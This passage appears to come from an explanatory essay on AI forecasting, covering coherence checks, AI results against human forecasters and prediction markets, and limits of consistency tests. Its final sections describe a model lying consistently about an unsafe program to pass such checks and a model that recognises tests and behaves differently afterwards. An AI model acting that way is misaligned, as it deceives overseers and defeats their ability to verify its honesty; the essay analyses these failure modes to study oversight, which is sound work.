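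There is some evidence that training a model for accuracy also makes it more coherent on the whole. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast, without rewarding consistency. It reports that training reduced the guaranteed profit on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15% overall and by 75% on questions joined by "and", although negation got worse. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for coherence could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. For example, answering 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

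### How AI forecasters compare with markets and people

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. AI caught up sooner on some measures. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, and on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

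Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that "parity" here means the difference was not statistically significant. Its author works with an AI forecasting company, but he compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches and says AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability.

Trading results are harder to interpret, because profits depend on timing and bet size as well as accuracy. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an experiment in which six leading language models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on the prediction market Kalshi, but the average loss on another market, Polymarket, was 1.1%. More recently, the company FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a Brier score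 0.02 better than the market's takes about 350 settled forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

AI forecasters also seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and experts quoted in that piece thought they still trailed the best humans. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true, as with the hospital's forecasts for options it didn't take, but consistency checks still work on such forecasts.

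### Coherent and wrong

Suppose that the login and payment functions of a program both contain security holes, and a model gives these answers.

| Claim | Model's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The login function is safe | 0.99 | False |
| The payment function is safe | 0.99 | False |
| Both are safe | 0.9801 | False |
| At least one is safe | 0.9999 | False |
| The login function has a hole | 0.01 | True |

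The answers are all badly wrong, but they follow the rules of probability. A reasoner would give these answers if it were 99% sure of each function and treated the two as independent.

No trader can guarantee a profit from these answers. If we average the trader's profit from any set of bets against them over all the possible cases, weighted by the model's own probabilities, the result is never positive, because a proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score to those same probabilities. But a profit in every case would make the average positive. This holds for any coherent set of probabilities, however inaccurate. With b = $1, a trader who knew about the holes could still make ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ $4.60 on the first claim alone, once somebody settled the bet.

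A coherent reasoner can be wrong about every basic claim, such as whether a program's login function is safe, though it must still accept that the function is either safe or not. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might one day catch dishonest models, on the assumption that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. But a strong reasoner could lie about an unsafe program and still pass these tests by answering every question as it would if the program were safe.

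The checker can make a consistent lie harder to maintain by including related claims that she can test herself. If the model rates the login function as safe, it also has to predict that the function will handle each input she tries. Any false claims then have to match her test results as well as each other. This would expose a security hole that ordinary inputs can trigger. But if only one input in 2¹⁰⁰ triggers the hole, the model can predict all her test results correctly and still lie about the function.

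### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might answer carefully during the test and differently afterwards. Suppose the checker thinks there is a 10% chance that a model behaves this way, and that such a model would pass 99% of the time. A model that behaves the same everywhere would pass 95% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it behaves well only under test becomes

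0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 10.4%.

If a model recognises a test and passes it, the tester learns that the model can give coherent answers in that situation, but not whether it does so at other times. A failure would still be informative, because inconsistent answers can't all be right.

Consistency checks may be easy for a model to detect. Paleka and colleagues had to filter out odd questions, such as one about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, and even a sensible question that joins two events with "and" looks different from what most people ask. One way to avoid this is to compare answers the model has already given to ordinary users, some of whom will have asked related questions, so that there is no test to detect. But this method can find only contradictions, so it would miss a coherent falsehood that the model gave to every user.
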